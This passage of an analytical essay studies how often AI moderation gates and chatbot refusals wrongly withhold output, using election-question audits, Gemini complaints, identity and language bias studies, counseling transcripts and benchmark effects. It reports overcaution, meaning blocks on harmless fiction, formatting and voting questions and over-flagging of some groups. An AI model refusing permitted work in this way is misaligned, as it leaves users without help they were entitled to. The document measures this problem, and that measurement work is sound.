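The method tests only the facts the team thought of, and invented messages tend to be tidier than real ones, so a gate that gets every pair right may still fail on real conversations.

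### User reports

User reports are the least reliable measure of false suppression, but they can reveal a sudden change. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on a site critical of AI, describes complaints about an update to Google's Gemini app in late August. Users reported blocks on ordinary fiction, and one said the app treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a "security risk". The app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

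People who complain are not a random sample, so their complaints don't give an error rate. But a jump in complaints that begins with a particular version is a good reason to immediately label the cases where that version withheld output.

A team can estimate how often users report false suppressions by comparing user reports with its labeled sample. If the sample implies 2,000 false suppressions in a month and users reported 40, about 1 in 50 was reported. The team can then look for languages or groups of users with unusually low reporting rates, where a small number of complaints would be falsely reassuring. This works only for products that tell users about the block.

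### Blocked election questions in 2024

Outsiders can run some of these tests without a company's help, and the most thorough examples concern elections. In 2023 and 2024, AI Forensics, a European group that audits algorithms, found factual errors in 30% of Microsoft Copilot's answers to simple election questions. According to the group's *Chatbots* (2024), Microsoft and Google then added "moderation layers" that made their chatbots decline such questions. The Guardian's *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024) reported that Google also restricted Gemini in countries voting that year.

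In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently the new layer worked on Copilot. They wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. They put each question to Copilot twice in each of ten languages, for a total of 2,000 queries, and tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand with a smaller set. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* comes from a separate investigation of chatbots that year.

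| Chatbot and questions | When | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, EU and US elections | Mid-2024 | 98% |
| Copilot, EU election, in English | Mid-2024 | 93% |
| Copilot, EU election, in Greek | Mid-2024 | 23% |
| Copilot, US election, in German | Mid-2024 | 20% |
| Copilot, EU election, average of four languages | Three months later | About 30% |
| Copilot, German state elections (AlgorithmWatch) | August 2024 | About 35% |
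| Copilot, German state elections (AlgorithmWatch) | Later | About 80% |

ChatGPT's website had almost no blocking of this kind. Copilot could answer a question in one language and block the same question in another. Stanusch and colleagues also tested pairs of questions that differed only in the keywords tying them to the US or EU election. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 91% of the US versions and 71.8% of the EU versions. In Dutch, it blocked 74% of the US versions and 39% of the EU versions, so Dutch users were much less likely to be blocked when they asked about their own election.

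The rates also changed within months. In English, the share of blocked questions about the EU election fell from 90% to 30%, while the share for German state elections more than doubled. Stanusch and colleagues discovered the drop by chance when they repeated their test. An audit like this has to state its date, and none of these figures describes Copilot or Gemini today.

Researchers disagree about whether a block is a success. Stanusch and colleagues treat it as protection against misinformation, so they count Greek users as worse served than English ones. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, treat it as possible censorship. They asked three chatbots about Russian, Ukrainian and US politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Google's Bard (now Gemini) consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search had the information.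 When they later tested Gemini, it restricted political information beyond what Google had officially confirmed.

A block rate can't settle this because it measures neither coverage nor false suppression. Measuring those also requires finding out what the blocked answers would have been. If 30% of Copilot's answers contained errors, blocking every question would have stopped 70 sound answers for every 30 faulty ones. By the cost formula, blocking is worthwhile if a faulty answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a sound one does good. I expect most election officials would accept that ratio for a registration deadline, which voters can look up on an official website. But blocking does much more harm to a Russian reader asking about Putin, who can't rely on official sources.

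### The 2026 midterms

By the 2026 US midterm elections, chatbots mostly answered voting questions. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 practical voting questions for each of ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, and the other 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong, so the models declined hardly any questions. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete.

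Other tests found fewer errors. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that factual error rates fell to zero between two rounds of testing, from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google's AI, although answers were often incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR story about a study of seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. NPR also got four of five chatbots to list candidates to vote for.

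If 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, blocking every answer would be worthwhile only if a misleading answer did at least about 16 times as much harm as a sound one did good. The studies define errors differently, so the comparison with 2024 is rough, but the case for a blanket block has clearly weakened. Requests for a list of candidates are a better target for blocking, because a provider may not want to recommend anyone, no matter how accurate its model is.

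The low number of declined questions may not hold for the consumer apps, because De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through APIs, which may lack the apps' election safeguards. In 2024, for example, Google told AlgorithmWatch that answers collected through Gemini's API could not be reproduced in the app, where it blocked election questions.

In October 2025, Lipphardt and colleagues compared the Gemini and ChatGPT websites with their APIs, using 100 sensitive questions and statements. GPT-4o classified 18% of the answers from each website as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from ChatGPT's. With so few prompts, gaps of that size could be due to chance. A separate classifier also found more moderation on the websites, but its rates were 82% and 58%. The finding that the websites moderate more is therefore more believable than any of the percentages,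 and an auditor who wants to know what ordinary users get should test the app.

### Telling a gate from a refusal

Outsiders testing an app often can't tell which component withheld an answer, because only developers see the codes that identify it. Stanusch and colleagues used the code of Copilot's web page and its fixed message, "Looks like I can't respond to this topic," to infer that Copilot had a separate blocking layer. Identical wording suggests such a layer, but a model can also learn to repeat a stock phrase.

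The cause is even less clear when the answers vary. AEI, a US think tank, describes a study in which models refused 14% of requests for material critical of governments that permit free speech, and 34% of requests about governments that restrict it. For China the figure was 45%. PBS reports that an oversight board studied such responses but could not determine their cause. The board suggested that the training data might be biased, or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. Outside counts of ads in ChatGPT are limited in a similar way, because an ad may be missing only because nobody bought the space.

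### Google's withdrawn health summaries

Sometimes a company withholds output for particular searches after a complaint, and outsiders can test how far the fix extends. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave misleading health information for some searches. For example, a summary of the normal range for liver blood tests didn't account for a patient's age or sex. Google stopped showing summaries for those searches, but the newspaper found that reworded searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced them.

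The newspaper's test suggests that Google blocked a list of searches rather than a subject, although it can't prove it. A team that blocks by list can check how many rewordings it misses by collecting 20 other ways of asking each listed search and counting how many the gate also catches. If it catches 3 of 20, coverage of that question is about 15%, even though the gate always catches the wording in the complaint.

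### Who is cut off more often

Error rates can differ between groups of users as well as between subjects. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured this for five moderation tools and nine identity groups. For each group, they divided the false-positive rate for text related to that group by the rate for all text:

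suppression = group's false-positive rate / overall false-positive rate

A value of 1 means the tool wrongly flags the group's text as often as any other. The data included more than 540,000 comments and other short texts, and about 24,000 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. A summary counted as harmless if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for teenagers.

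| Tool | Harmless longer texts wrongly flagged | Worst-affected group | Suppression for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with Anthropic's moderation prompt | 8% | Men | 2.96 |
| Llama Guard | 6% | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3% | Men | 5.05 |

Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the harmless longer texts related to men. Violent plots may explain this more than the mention of men does, since Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries differ in more than identity. Text about non-Christian religions fared worse than average across all the tools. The reasons for the flags also followed stereotypes. For example, the tools were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm. A gate with that fault might show a crisis line to someone who had only mentioned using a wheelchair.

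To isolate the effect of the identity words, the researchers used short phrases in which only those words changed. OpenAI had trained its tool on similar phrases, and the tool's suppression score was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. For men, the score was zero on the short phrases but 5.05 on the longer texts, so a company that tests only short phrases like these could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

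Different tools also treat the same group differently. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems for detecting hate speech and found that the systems disagreed more about groups defined by education, interest or class than about those defined by race or gender. Some language may have no single correct label. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation fails to capture how much attitudes toward reclaimed slurs vary within a community.

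#### Languages

No language is consistently the most restricted. Copilot blocked English speakers most, while Bard did not answer questions about Putin in Russian. In a test on seven facts about the war in Ukraine, reported in the Kyiv Independent, the Russian chatbot Alice refused 86% of the questions (six of seven) in English. In Russian, it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers. An auditor who tested only in English would have found Alice overcautious and missed the propaganda.

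Even the script a prompt is written in can affect a model's answer. Ahmed (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, gave seven models the same prompts in Simplified Chinese, the standard in mainland China, and in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Simplified prompts drew more neutral and less opinionated answers. Counting only blocked answers would have missed this difference, because it was in what the models wrote.

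#### Professionals

Counselors, like virologists, can set off a gate by doing their ordinary work, a large part of which is giving advice. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 counseling transcripts through three moderation tools. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material, and about 90% of those flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice.

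The flags did little to identify bad counseling. Llama Guard caught 34% of the therapist responses that people had judged toxic or inappropriate, and its published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 33% of the acceptable ones. OpenAI's tool and Google's ShieldGemma rarely flagged anything, and they missed 91% and 97% of the bad responses, respectively. A company that built a product for counselors on any of these tools would need to retrain the tool or write a new rule.

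Unequal treatment across languages can be measured with a small number of labels. If about a fifth of a gate's firings are wrong, labeling roughly 66 firings per language is enough for a first estimate, or 660 for ten languages. The company usually knows a conversation's language but not the user's religion, disability or profession, so it has to use matched pairs and volunteers to measure unequal treatment of those groups.

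### What a gate does to other measurements

A gate can also distort tests of the model behind it. Vals AI published two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the safeguards were active for both. Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers blocked, but it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals counted every blocked question as a failure.

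The 37.6-point gap between the two scores is the share of all questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so neither score measures Fable 5's own ability. If Opus gets about 90% of such questions right, the classifiers blocked about 42% of the test, and Fable 5 answered roughly 95% of the rest correctly. On the firm's overall index, the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%, so a reader who saw only the overall result would not suspect that the classifiers had any effect.

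Scoring only the questions that the model answered can also bias the result, because the blocked ones may be unusually hard or easy. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, checked for this by scoring other models on the same subset. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a switch to Opus, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the same tasks. On all tasks, including those that Opus took over, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. GPT-5.5's score hardly changed, which suggests that the blocked tasks were about as hard as the others.

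Evaluators can also miss the switch. Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so anyone who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus's work.

The same thing can happen when researchers use a model as a measuring instrument. Lipphardt and colleagues had planned to use Gemini as a judge, but its API blocked every attempt for safety reasons. *A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025) examines how safety guardrails affect the quality of labels that language models produce. When a team tests its own gate, the labeling model may decline to label the conversations that matter most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe, and the model declines to label 10 of those and 5 harmless ones. If the team drops all 15, the base rate appears to be about 1% when it is really 2%, and the missing conversations are probably the most serious ones,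 so people should label those 15 instead.
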